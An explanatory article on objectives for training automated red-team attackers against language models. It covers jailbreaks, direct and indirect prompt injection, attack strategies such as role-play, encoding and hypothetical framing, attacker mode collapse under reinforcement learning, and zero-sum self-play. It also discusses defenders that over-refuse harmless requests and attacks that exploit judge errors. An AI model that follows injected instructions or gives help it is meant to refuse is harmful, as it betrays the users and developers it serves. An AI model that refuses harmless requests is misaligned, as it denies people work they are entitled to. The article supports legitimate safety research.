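# Training objectives for automated red-team attackers

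## What does an automated attacker do, and what can it be rewarded for?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it for AI as structured, often adversarial testing to find flaws, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. People did this by hand at first and still do, but it is expensive, and a team of testers can think of only a limited number of attacks. Microsoft prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but had to take it down in 2016 after users found one that the company had missed.

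In automated red teaming, one language model, the attacker, writes test inputs, and the model under test, the defender, answers them. A judge then decides which answers count as failures. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) set out this arrangement, and later work has kept it.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker at OpenAI on goals that included a harmless one, making the defender mention that the user has won a car. Suppose the defender is an assistant that summarises web pages. One turn of the loop then runs as follows.

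1. The attacker receives the goal and writes a short text.
2. The text goes into a web page that a user has asked the defender to summarise.
3. The defender reads the page and writes its summary.
4. The judge, here another language model, reads the summary and answers one question: does it mention winning a car? The probability that the judge gives to "yes" is the score.
5. A training algorithm takes the score as a reward and adjusts the attacker's weights.

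The other goals were just as mild, and included urging the user to exercise daily and answering like a pirate. A language model can produce hundreds of such goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The judge doesn't have to be a language model. Perez and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise offensive replies, and they mention that a few lines of code could instead look for a social security number. Any judge makes mistakes, and these shape the attacker because training pushes it towards whatever scores well. If the judge misses one type of failure, the attacker isn't rewarded for producing it.

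### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most trained attackers look for jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model disobey higher-priority instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attacker that OpenAI trained at very large scale, divides injections by where the text appears. In a direct injection, the user's own message tries to override the instructions of the developer or the system. An indirect injection appears in something the defender reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or the output of a tool. A third party plants it, and NIST points out that the user is often the victim. Both kinds of injection exploit the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel.

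Success means something different in each case. After a jailbreak, the harm is in the answer, so a general detector of harmful content is a usable judge, though it helps to know the attacker's goal. Beutel and colleagues averaged two scores, one from a moderation model and one for whether the answer met that goal. Wallace and colleagues used a rubric that measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

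A successful injection may contain nothing harmful. A sentence about winning a car is a failure only because nobody with the authority to ask for it did so. No single detector can recognise such failures, so the judge has to know the attack's goal. Sometimes the judge can be a program. In some of the direct-injection tasks in *GPT-Red*, the higher-priority instruction is never to reveal a PIN, and code checks whether the defender revealed it. Refusing is usually an acceptable answer to a jailbreak, but an agent that meets an injected instruction should ignore it and finish the user's task.

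Papers also differ in how they measure attack success rate (ASR). Perez and colleagues report the share of all replies that the judge flags. Wallace and colleagues, in one of their experiments, count a test case as broken if at least one of several attempts succeeds. These measures can give very different results. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

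### The basic objective

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train an attacker. The attacker is a probability distribution over texts. The algorithm samples a batch of attacks from it, has each one scored, and adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It then repeats the process with a new batch. The algorithm only needs to be able to send inputs to the defender and read its answers, so it works without examples of good attacks or access to the defender's internals.

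Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, write out the objective behind this procedure. In slightly simpler notation, it is

maximise over A:  E[ J(x, y) ],  where x ~ A and y ~ D(x)

Here A is the attacker's distribution, x is an attack drawn from it, D(x) is the defender's distribution of answers to that attack, y is one such answer, and J is the judge's score between 0 and 1. E is the average over both draws, since the defender may answer the same attack differently. If the judge gives only 0 or 1, this average equals the ASR per attempt.

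Training of this kind works. Perez and colleagues first prompted a language model to write half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. Training the question writer with reinforcement learning raised that figure to over 40% in the most aggressive setting.

That setting had the weakest KL penalty, a term that most attackers' objectives include. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the trained attacker's from that of a reference model, usually the attacker's own starting point. The penalty subtracts a multiple of that distance from the reward. The attacker therefore loses reward if it often writes a text that the starting model would almost never have written, but not if the text is as common as before. The multiplier sets how much extra success is needed to offset a given amount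 of drift. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) observes that staying close to the reference model almost always means giving up some reward. Perez and colleagues accepted that loss to stop the attacker from settling on a single text. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty keeps the search among texts that a human could read.

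### Three uses of an attacker

Nothing so far says that expected success is the right thing to maximise. That depends on what the attacker is for.

If someone only wants to know whether the defender can be broken, one working attack settles the question, so a reward for success alone fits well. Variety has some value only if the attacker finds no working attack. Perez and colleagues treat a clean result as evidence of low risk only on the kinds of input that were tried, so an attacker that tries just one kind has tested very little.

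A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know the ways it fails, including the rare ones. For that purpose, coverage matters and attack success rate (ASR) is close to irrelevant. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues that red teaming is not a pure reward-maximisation problem, because maximising the score drives the attacker towards a few high-scoring modes. Variety alone is no better. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers have tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that do not work. The reward therefore has to depend on both the variety of the attacks and their effectiveness.

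The remaining use is adversarial training, in which the attacks become training data for the defender. An attack's value then depends on whether it beats the current defender, which changes with every update. Wallace and colleagues argue that models trained on a fixed set of attacks soon overfit to its patterns and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. This is a reason to train the attacker alongside the defender.

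An automated attacker can also expose a failure that a security tester would ignore, which is refusing harmless requests. A defender that sees only attacks can score perfectly by refusing everything. To prevent this, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has its attacker disguise harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and rewards it when the defender refuses a harmless one.

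### When the defender trains too

Once the attacker and defender both learn, the best attack depends on what the defender has learned to resist. We can describe this using terms from game theory. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Suppose an attacker can use role-play (asking the model to answer as a character) or encoding (disguising the request in a cipher), and the defender can guard against only one at a time. Each cell below lists the attacker's payoff first.

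| | Defender guards against role-play | Defender guards against encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses role-play | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Attacker uses encoding | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum and the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar, 2023) explains that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value, which is an average payoff that one player can guarantee whatever the other does, while the other can guarantee its negative. The value of this game is 0.

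A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices in the table qualifies. If the attacker always uses role-play, the defender does best to guard against role-play. The attacker then does better with encoding, so the defender switches to guarding against encoding, and the attacker returns to role-play. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, picking each option half the time. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* recounts John Nash's proof that, under certain restrictions on strategies and payoffs, every game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

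The attacker in this table uses both kinds of attack even though it is rewarded only for success. It varies its attacks only because the defender can respond. A real attacker's strategy is a distribution over texts rather than a choice between two rows, and training may never get near an equilibrium.

In a non-zero-sum game the payoffs are not exact opposites, so both players can do well or badly together. Nachbar gives the textbook example, the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people each choose meeting place A or B. The first gets 8 and the second gets 10 if both choose A, the reverse if both choose B, and neither gets anything if they choose differently. Each prefers a different place, but both would rather meet than not, and meeting at either place is an equilibrium. An attacker and a defender can be in a similar position. A defender that answers in gibberish has failed, but the attacker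 need not benefit, and Paulus and colleagues design their rewards so that it doesn't.

### Four families of objective, and a toy defender

The objectives in use fall into four families. With a success-only objective, the attacker's reward is the judge's score against a fixed defender, often with a KL penalty, as in the work of Perez and colleagues. A zero-sum objective trains both the attacker and the defender, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Liu and colleagues built their system around this objective. A non-zero-sum objective also trains both models but gives the attacker its own goal, as Paulus and colleagues do. A diversity-rewarded objective rewards both success and difference from other attacks, as in the work of Beutel and colleagues.

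The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains an attacker against a frozen defender, then trains the two in alternation. On harmful goals, the defender's reward is one minus the attacker's success. These sum to one rather than zero, but the constant doesn't affect either side's best strategy, so this part of the scheme is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The attacker also earns auxiliary rewards that have no counterpart in the defender's reward.

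A made-up defender shows what the simplest of these objectives asks for. Four kinds of attack exist against it, and they succeed with probability 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The defender stays fixed. The attacker chooses only how often to use each kind, with shares q₁ to q₄ that add up to 1, and its expected success is

ASR = 0.8q₁ + 0.6q₂ + 0.4q₃ + 0.1q₄

This is a weighted average of the four probabilities, so it can never exceed 0.8. Moving one percentage point of attempts from the second kind to the first adds 0.002 to the ASR, and moving one from the fourth kind to the first adds 0.007. The ASR therefore reaches its maximum of 0.8 when every attempt is of the first kind, and an attacker that does this finds only one of the four kinds of failure. The success-only objective ranks an attacker that splits its attempts evenly far lower, with an ASR of 0.475, even though in 40 attempts that attacker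 could expect 8, 6, 4 and 1 successes from the four kinds.

Korbak and colleagues show that, in general, maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several only if they tie. This holds even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures exactly what people want, so better search or a better judge would not prevent it. In practice, other features of learning also narrow the range of attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs with a success-only reward in which success kept rising while the spread of attacks fell to between 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's.

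The narrow attacker is excellent for finding out whether the toy defender breaks at all, because three independent attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time. It is less useful for mapping the defender's weaknesses, since it misses three of the four kinds of attack. It is also a slow source of training data. If the developer trains the defender until the first kind of attack never works, the second kind still succeeds six times in ten, and the attacker has to train again to find it. The attacker would settle on the fourth kind only after three rounds of repair, and each repair would have to hold while the developer made the next one.

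## Why does an attacker rewarded only for success repeat one attack?

In the first experiments with trained attackers, attacks became less varied as they succeeded more often. Perez and colleagues used one 280-billion-parameter language model to write questions in four ways, and put all the questions to the same chatbot. The simplest way was to prompt the model for a list of questions to ask someone. They then added five earlier questions to the prompt, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. Next, they used supervised learning to fine-tune the model on the questions that had drawn such replies. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning, at three strengths of KL penalty.

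They measured the variety of the questions in several ways. Self-BLEU measures how much each question's wording overlaps with that of the others, so a higher score means less variety. They also counted how many of the three-word sequences in the questions were unique. The last row of the table shows results for questions that paid workers wrote to provoke chatbots.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
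|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Prompting with examples | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Among the automated methods, more success always came with less variety, but the size of the loss varied a lot. Adding examples to the prompt doubled the share of offensive replies and lowered the share of unique sequences by less than four points. Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty had a success rate five points higher than supervised learning, and its share of unique sequences was only one point lower. Reducing the penalty slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35, doubled the success rate and nearly halved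 the share of unique sequences. At 0.30, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker mostly generated questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, because these often succeeded.

Prompting alone was the least successful method, but it was very useful for diagnosis. It produced 18,444 questions that drew offensive replies, and Perez and colleagues sorted these questions into 100 clusters to learn why the chatbot failed. One cluster contained questions about what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, and another contained questions about embarrassing moments. The prompted questions also drew 1,709 replies that repeated passages from the chatbot's training data, although nobody had rewarded the question writer for finding this failure.

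Beutel and colleagues attribute this trade-off to overfitting to the reward. The way a training algorithm turns scores into updates explains how this overfitting happens.

### How a small lead grows

Many recent attackers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares attacks with one another. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same harmful request, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then computes a group-relative advantage for every attack:

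advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an attack more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 attacks in a group of 16 succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

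The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is in the group. A single success among 16 attacks gets +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the standard deviation is zero, and the usual implementations set every advantage to zero. The formula doesn't depend on what the attacks look like, so if four of the 16 succeed, each gets +1.73 whether they are four copies of one attack or four different attacks.

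A pattern that works slightly better than the rest can therefore come to appear in most attacks. Suppose 10% of an attacker's texts share a certain opening, and those texts succeed 30% of the time while the others succeed 20% of the time. If the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.43, the average advantage of texts with the opening is higher by 0.10 / 0.43, or about 0.23. The effect of each update depends on the learning rate, but suppose each one multiplies the odds of using the opening by e^0.23, about 1.26. The opening then appears in 53% of attacks after 10 updates and 92% after 20. By that point the attacker has lost most of its variety, while its overall success rate has risen only from 21% to 29%.

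The better pattern wins here because it really is better. But even patterns that work equally well don't keep their shares. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

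rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The probabilities appear on the right side of the formula because a learner reinforces an outcome only when it produces that outcome. Suppose an attacker uses one pattern 30% of the time and another 20% of the time, and both always work, while its other attacks always fail. The average reward is 0.5, so both patterns have a = 0.5. Multiplying each pattern's probability by a gives 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common pattern's lead grows even though it works no better, and its larger share then increases the lead further. The formula also implies that a common pattern can extend its lead over a rarer one that works better, at least for a while, so the attack that gets repeated need not be the best one available.

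The attacker has trouble recovering a pattern once it has become rare. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that as a solution's probability shrinks towards zero, so do the chance of sampling it and the expected size of its training signal. A pattern that the attacker uses 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 samples, while one it uses 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance.

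Explanations differ for why the attacker collapses onto one attack. Sinha and colleagues call collapse a structural consequence of maximising expected reward. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute it to the training dynamics. They point out that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't favour collapse, since a learner that split its output among several perfect solutions would score just as well as one that repeated a single solution. Both explanations can be right about red teaming. When one kind of attack works best, the objective favours repeating it, as Korbak and colleagues showed. When several work equally well, the objective doesn't favour any of them, but the training dynamics still lead the attacker to settle on one.

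Sinha and colleagues stress that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure to repeat one attack and needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a weak penalty fails when the reward is pass or fail. The ideal model would produce only valid outputs and still spread its probability over many of them, but a real model may be unable to represent that distribution. Repeating one valid output is easier because the model only has to learn which word comes next at each position.

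### Looking for the cause in a real attacker

These arguments concern idealised learners. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point where the narrowing begins in a real training loop. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model and the defender a smaller one. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests, for a total of 1,536. A classifier marked each attack as a success or a failure, and this mark was the only reward. The training objective also included a KL penalty with a very small weight (0.005). The attacker's instructions described no strategies, so any preference for one came from the model or from training.

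Tava measures variety with attack diversity retention (ADR). After each iteration the attacker writes eight attacks on each of 26 requests that it doesn't train on. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, places texts with similar meanings close together. For each request b, let d_b(u) be the average distance between pairs of attacks after iteration u, and d_b(0) the same average for the untrained attacker. Then

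ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

with both sums running over the same requests. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks on a request are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. The measure can rise above 1.

Six mechanisms could lower it:

- Defender adaptation: the defender learns to refuse some attacks, and fewer kinds still work.
- Success edge: some attacks work better than others for reasons unrelated to training, and any learner that follows success will drift towards them.
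- Reward reinforcement: training makes successful attacks more common, which produces more of the same successes to train on.
- Row cap: each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the selection might favour one kind.
- Update size: a few very large updates might throw the attacker into a narrow region.
- Measurement: ADR might fall because attacks get longer, say, while the variety of strategies stays the same.

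To separate them, Tava trained the attacker for 24 iterations in each of three arms. In the co-trained arm, the defender also trained, after every second attacker iteration. In the second arm, the defender stayed frozen. The third arm matched the co-trained arm but halved the attacker's learning rate. The table shows the attacker's success against the untrained defender in every arm.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
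|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeed at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The attacker facing a frozen defender gives the clearest evidence that defender adaptation isn't the main cause of the narrowing. It lost half of its spread by iteration 12, sooner than the others, even though its defender never changed. The co-trained attacker had narrowed about as much by iteration 24.

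The attacker with half the learning rate had barely learned to attack by iteration 12, when its attacks still looked diverse, so it is fairer to compare attackers at similar success rates. Among checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 in the co-trained arm, 0.75 with half the learning rate and 0.68 with a frozen defender. Each average comes from one to four checkpoints.

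Success also rose before diversity fell. At iteration 8, the co-trained attacker could break the untrained defender on 92% of the 26 requests within eight tries, and its ADR was 1.105, higher than at the start of training. A developer who stopped training there would have had an effective attacker whose attacks were still varied.

### What the successful attacks had in common

If reward reinforcement causes the repetition, the attacks that earn the reward should already be more alike than the rest. Tava reanalysed 72 attacker updates from three runs in an earlier study, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In all 72, the successful attacks on a request were more alike than the full pool of attacks on it. This was also true in the new arms, where the average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the average distance in the pool. A random selection from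 the pool would on average be as spread out as the pool, so the smaller number of successful attacks doesn't explain the difference. However, the 72 comparisons are far from independent, because they follow only three attackers as they changed.

Attacks also succeeded more often when they resembled an earlier success. For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request from the previous iteration. New attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points more often when that earlier attack had succeeded than when it had failed. This gap was nearly identical in the three arms over iterations 2 to 12. In the co-trained arm, it was 14 points just after a defender update and 13 points otherwise. It should have dropped after each update if the defender were learning to block the latest successful attacks.

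The repetition shows most plainly in the first four words of each attack. The most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of the co-trained attacker's training attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over iterations 21 to 24. The final share was 80% to 92% with a frozen defender and 62% to 77% with half the learning rate. Attacks on different requests also grew more alike, so the attacker was using much the same pattern whatever the request.

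The attacker abandoned attacks that still worked. Late in co-training, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%. This modest difference can nearly eliminate the others because the advantage formula compares each attack with the batch average. When 85% of attacks share the opening, that average is close to the opening's own success rate, so attacks with the opening get an average advantage of about +0.03 and the others about −0.17. In Tava's records, training first favoured the common opening, with average advantages of +0.07 to +0.28 over iterations 9 to 14. Later, it mainly penalised the other attacks, which had average advantages of −0.12 to −0.18, while attacks with the opening were close to zero.

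Early lucky successes may help set the direction in which an attacker narrows, but the narrowing continues without them. When a group contains only one success, that success earns an advantage of +3.87. In the three earlier runs, such groups supplied between 45% and 66% of all positive advantage over the first three updates. By the last three updates their share had fallen to between 2% and 8%, and the attackers were still narrowing.

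The row cap had almost no effect, since the selected attacks were as diverse as the full set to within 2%. Narrowing doesn't require large updates, because the attacker with half the learning rate made only small ones and still lost 30% of its spread. But a bad early update may have made the frozen arm narrow sooner. That arm had the biggest jump away from its starting model, at iteration 2, and was the first to narrow.

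### Did the attacker lose strategies or just wording?

Part of the fall in ADR comes from length. Longer attacks tend to be closer together under this encoder, and the average attack grew from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, ADR at iteration 24 was 0.68 in the co-trained arm, 0.57 with a frozen defender and 0.84 with half the learning rate. Length therefore accounts for about half of the apparent fall with half the learning rate and much less with a frozen defender. These adjusted figures are rough because most late pairs were in the longest length band.

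Tava also compared the three-word sequences in each pair of attacks, but this measure of word overlap did not detect the narrowing. The average distance stayed between 98% and 104% of its value at the first iteration. That value was already 0.95 out of a possible 1, because even the early attacks on a request had few sequences in common. A shared four-word opening adds only two common sequences, in an attack that contains perhaps fifty. Perez and colleagues could detect repetition by counting words because their attacker wrote short questions and had settled on one topic, but this kind of measure can miss repetition when an attacker writes longer text.

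ADR can also miss differences in strategy, as the earlier study's three runs show. That study automatically sorted successful attacks into seven families and a remainder. Two of its attackers ended with almost the same ADR, 0.64 and 0.62. In the run that ended at 0.64, 79% of successful attacks used hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment. In the other run, four families accounted for 32%, 30%, 19% and 17% of successes. The two attackers had lost a similar amount of spread but differed greatly in the range of strategies that still worked for them. Assessing coverage therefore requires looking at strategies as well as the distance between texts.

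With other tasks, a program can count the different solutions exactly. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained models on problems with many right answers, such as colouring a graph, and used a program to identify which answer each output gave. For a 3-billion-parameter model, correct answers were less diverse after training than before in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of problem and three training algorithms, including GRPO. This result makes it unlikely that the narrowing in red teaming is merely an artifact of the encoder, but it doesn't show how many attack strategies Tava's attackers lost.

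### How strong is the case against the reward?

Tava concludes that the success-only reward appears to start the narrowing, and that the attacker narrows toward whichever attack has an edge in success. The records fit this account, but each arm ran only once, from the same random seed, and chance has a large effect early in training. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their ADR differed by 0.16 by the end of the second.

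That weakens the paper's claim that training the defender delays narrowing by about six iterations. The estimate compares iteration 16 in the co-trained arm with iteration 10 in the frozen arm. But the three earlier runs also trained the defender, and their ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, hardly later than with a frozen defender. The new co-trained arm may just have been slow to narrow. Each defender update was also small, at about 12 optimisation steps, so more training per update could have a different effect. The evidence is firmer that an attacker can narrow without any defender updates.

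A single classifier judged every attack, with no human check. The favoured pattern may exploit a real weakness in the defender, or it may exploit the classifier's mistakes, in which case it is not evidence of a flaw in the defender. The records aren't enough to tell which, but scoring the same attacks with another judge would help.

The biggest gap is that Tava never changed the reward. The study also did not measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely, which is the central link in the proposed loop. The indirect evidence for that link is mixed. In the earlier runs, how over-represented a family was among the winners barely predicted how much it grew in the next iteration, with rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The correlations in the new arms were higher, between 0.30 and 0.65. Families may be too coarse a category to show the effect, since in one earlier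 run the mix of families became more even while the attacks within each family became more alike.

Making the attacker's word choice more random doesn't seem to be enough to stop the repetition. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites theoretical work that traces the loss of randomness mainly to words that are both likely and well rewarded, which resembles the feedback loop above on a smaller scale. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports trying two methods to counteract this loss on a GRPO attacker that had collapsed onto a few framings. A bonus for randomness improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other method kept the word choice random but left the dominant strategy unchanged, since an attacker can reword an attack without changing how it works.

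The two studies closest to the missing experiment are from outside red teaming. Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often that outcome appeared in the group, so common successes received less reward. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four. d'Aliberti and colleagues kept the reward unchanged but stored one example of each correct solution found and kept training on all of them equally. When they added this method to a variant of GRPO, the chance that two correct answers were different rose from 0.4% to 38%, averaged over their five kinds of problem, and the share of problems solved within eight tries rose from 44% to 75%.

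In both cases, changing the training signal prevented much of the collapse, and in the second it also improved success. But both methods depend on knowing when two outcomes are the same. A grid position or a checking program determines this immediately, but for attacks on a language model, someone has to decide what counts as the same attack.

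## Does a zero-sum game against the defender produce a better attacker?

A zero-sum game between attacker and defender avoids having to define which attacks count as the same. The attacker earns reward only when an attack works, with no bonus for variety. But the defender trains as well, so an attack stops earning reward once the defender has learned to resist it.

Let r(x, y) be the defender's reward for giving answer y to prompt x. It is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The attacker receives −r(x, y). The two players then pursue a min-max objective:

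min over A, max over D:  E[ r(x, y) ],  where x ~ A and y ~ D(x)

The attacker chooses its distribution A to minimize the average, and the defender chooses D to maximize it. The main change from the success-only objective is that D is no longer fixed.

Against the earlier toy defender, the two best kinds of attack succeed with probability 0.8 and 0.6. If the defender stays fixed, an attacker that switches from the first kind to the second lowers its success rate by 0.2. If the defender learns to stop the first kind nine times in ten, the same switch raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.6. But the attacker can learn to switch only if it sometimes tries the second kind, and an attacker that has already narrowed to the first kind may never do so.

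Arguments for this objective often conflate three claims: that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, that training reaches one, and that the attacker finds more kinds of attack along the way. Only the first has been proved. The other two are empirical, and neither follows from the first.

### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam system uses shared-weight self-play, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions.

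1. The model, as attacker, receives a seed request, which is harmful half the time and harmless the other half.
2. It reasons in private about how to disguise the request, then writes the disguised version.
3. The same model, as defender, sees only the disguised version. It also reasons in private before it answers.
4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
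5. Both roles receive their rewards, and one update changes the shared weights.

The defender also trains on seed requests that the attacker has not disguised. Its reward has a harm component worth h and a refusal component worth f.

| Prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Safe answer that isn't a refusal | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
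| Harmless | Safe answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + f |

This part of the attacker's reward is the exact negative of the defender's, so it is zero-sum. The game also has two terms that are not zero-sum. Each role gains or loses a set amount depending on whether it keeps its reasoning and its answer in the required format, so both can gain at once. The attacker also gains, with no matching loss for the defender, if its attack is faithful, meaning that WildGuard puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as its seed, harmful or harmless.

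Liu and colleagues reinterpret these extra terms as softly enforced rules of the game, which allow only attackers that follow the format and can still write harmless prompts. Under this interpretation, the payoff stays zero-sum, but any guarantee covers only attackers that obey the rules.

### What the theorem proves

According to the theorem, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe answer to every possible prompt, as judged by the reward model. The proof is by contradiction and assumes that a refusal is always safe and earns zero reward.

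1. Suppose that attacker A* and defender D* are at an equilibrium, but D* gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x₀.
2. An attacker that always sent x₀ would hold the defender to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so A* must already hold D* to −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would earn 0 against A*, as it would against any attacker.
4. D* could therefore gain by refusing everything, so it wasn't at an equilibrium after all.

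The proof shows that an equilibrium defender does at least as well as one that refuses everything. It relies mainly on the assumption about refusals, which gives the defender a fallback that no attacker can exploit.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. In that case, the same steps show only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. If helpful answers earn +1, a defender that is helpful half the time and unsafe the other half meets that bound. This problem is limited to prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends, because on any prompt it does send, the defender would gain by replacing each unsafe answer with a refusal. The problem also doesn't arise on prompts where no safe answer earns more than a refusal, because even one unsafe answer would pull the average below zero.

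In Self-RedTeam's actual training, refusing everything guarantees the defender h − f rather than zero, while a harmful answer to a prompt that WildGuard considers harmless earns −h + f. The proof therefore holds here only if h is larger than f. If they are equal, both rewards are zero, and the proof can't rule out harmful answers to disguised prompts that WildGuard misclassifies as harmless.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward closer to the theorem's. It trains an attacker, a defender and a judge as separate models, and gives the defender −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful. Self-RedTeam's reward, by contrast, scores a flat refusal of a harmful prompt higher than a safe answer that offers constructive guidance.

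### Refusing everything is also an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that the theorem's game allows a defender to be safe but useless. A small version of the argument needs only two prompts and three kinds of defender. The numbers are the defender's rewards.

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only the harmful prompt | 0 | +1 |
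| Answer everything | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the attacker always sends the harmful prompt and the defender refuses everything. The defender can't gain by changing, since its alternatives earn 0 and −1 on that prompt. The attacker can't gain either, because this defender refuses both prompts, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. But the same attacker and the sensible defender in the middle row are also at an equilibrium, since the attacker would lose by switching to the harmless prompt.

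Both defenders earn zero and behave identically on the one prompt that the attacker sends, so the game's score does not favour the sensible one. In the general version, always refusing is an equilibrium strategy for the defender if the attacker sends only prompts on which no safe answer scores higher than a refusal. An ideal defender, which gives the best safe answer to every prompt, pushes the attacker towards those prompts. A zero-sum attacker gains nothing by sending a harmless question that the defender could answer well.

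The criticism applies more to the theorem than to Self-RedTeam. Half the training prompts start from harmless seeds, and refusing a harmless prompt earns the defender 2f less than answering it safely. A defender that refused everything could therefore increase its reward by answering harmless prompts safely.

That protection isn't always enough. WildJailbreak is a dataset of plain and disguised requests. Liu and colleagues used the plain ones as seeds and kept the disguised ones for testing. When they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without private reasoning, only 2% of the disguised harmful requests worked, but the model's compliance with harmless requests that looked harmful fell from 98% to 53%. With private reasoning, the model complied with 85% of those harmless requests, and 14% of the disguised harmful ones worked.

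### Does training reach an equilibrium?

The proof assumes an equilibrium and gives no reason to expect that training will find one. In the earlier game of role-play and encoding, two players who keep switching to their best reply repeat the same cycle of choices and never settle. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

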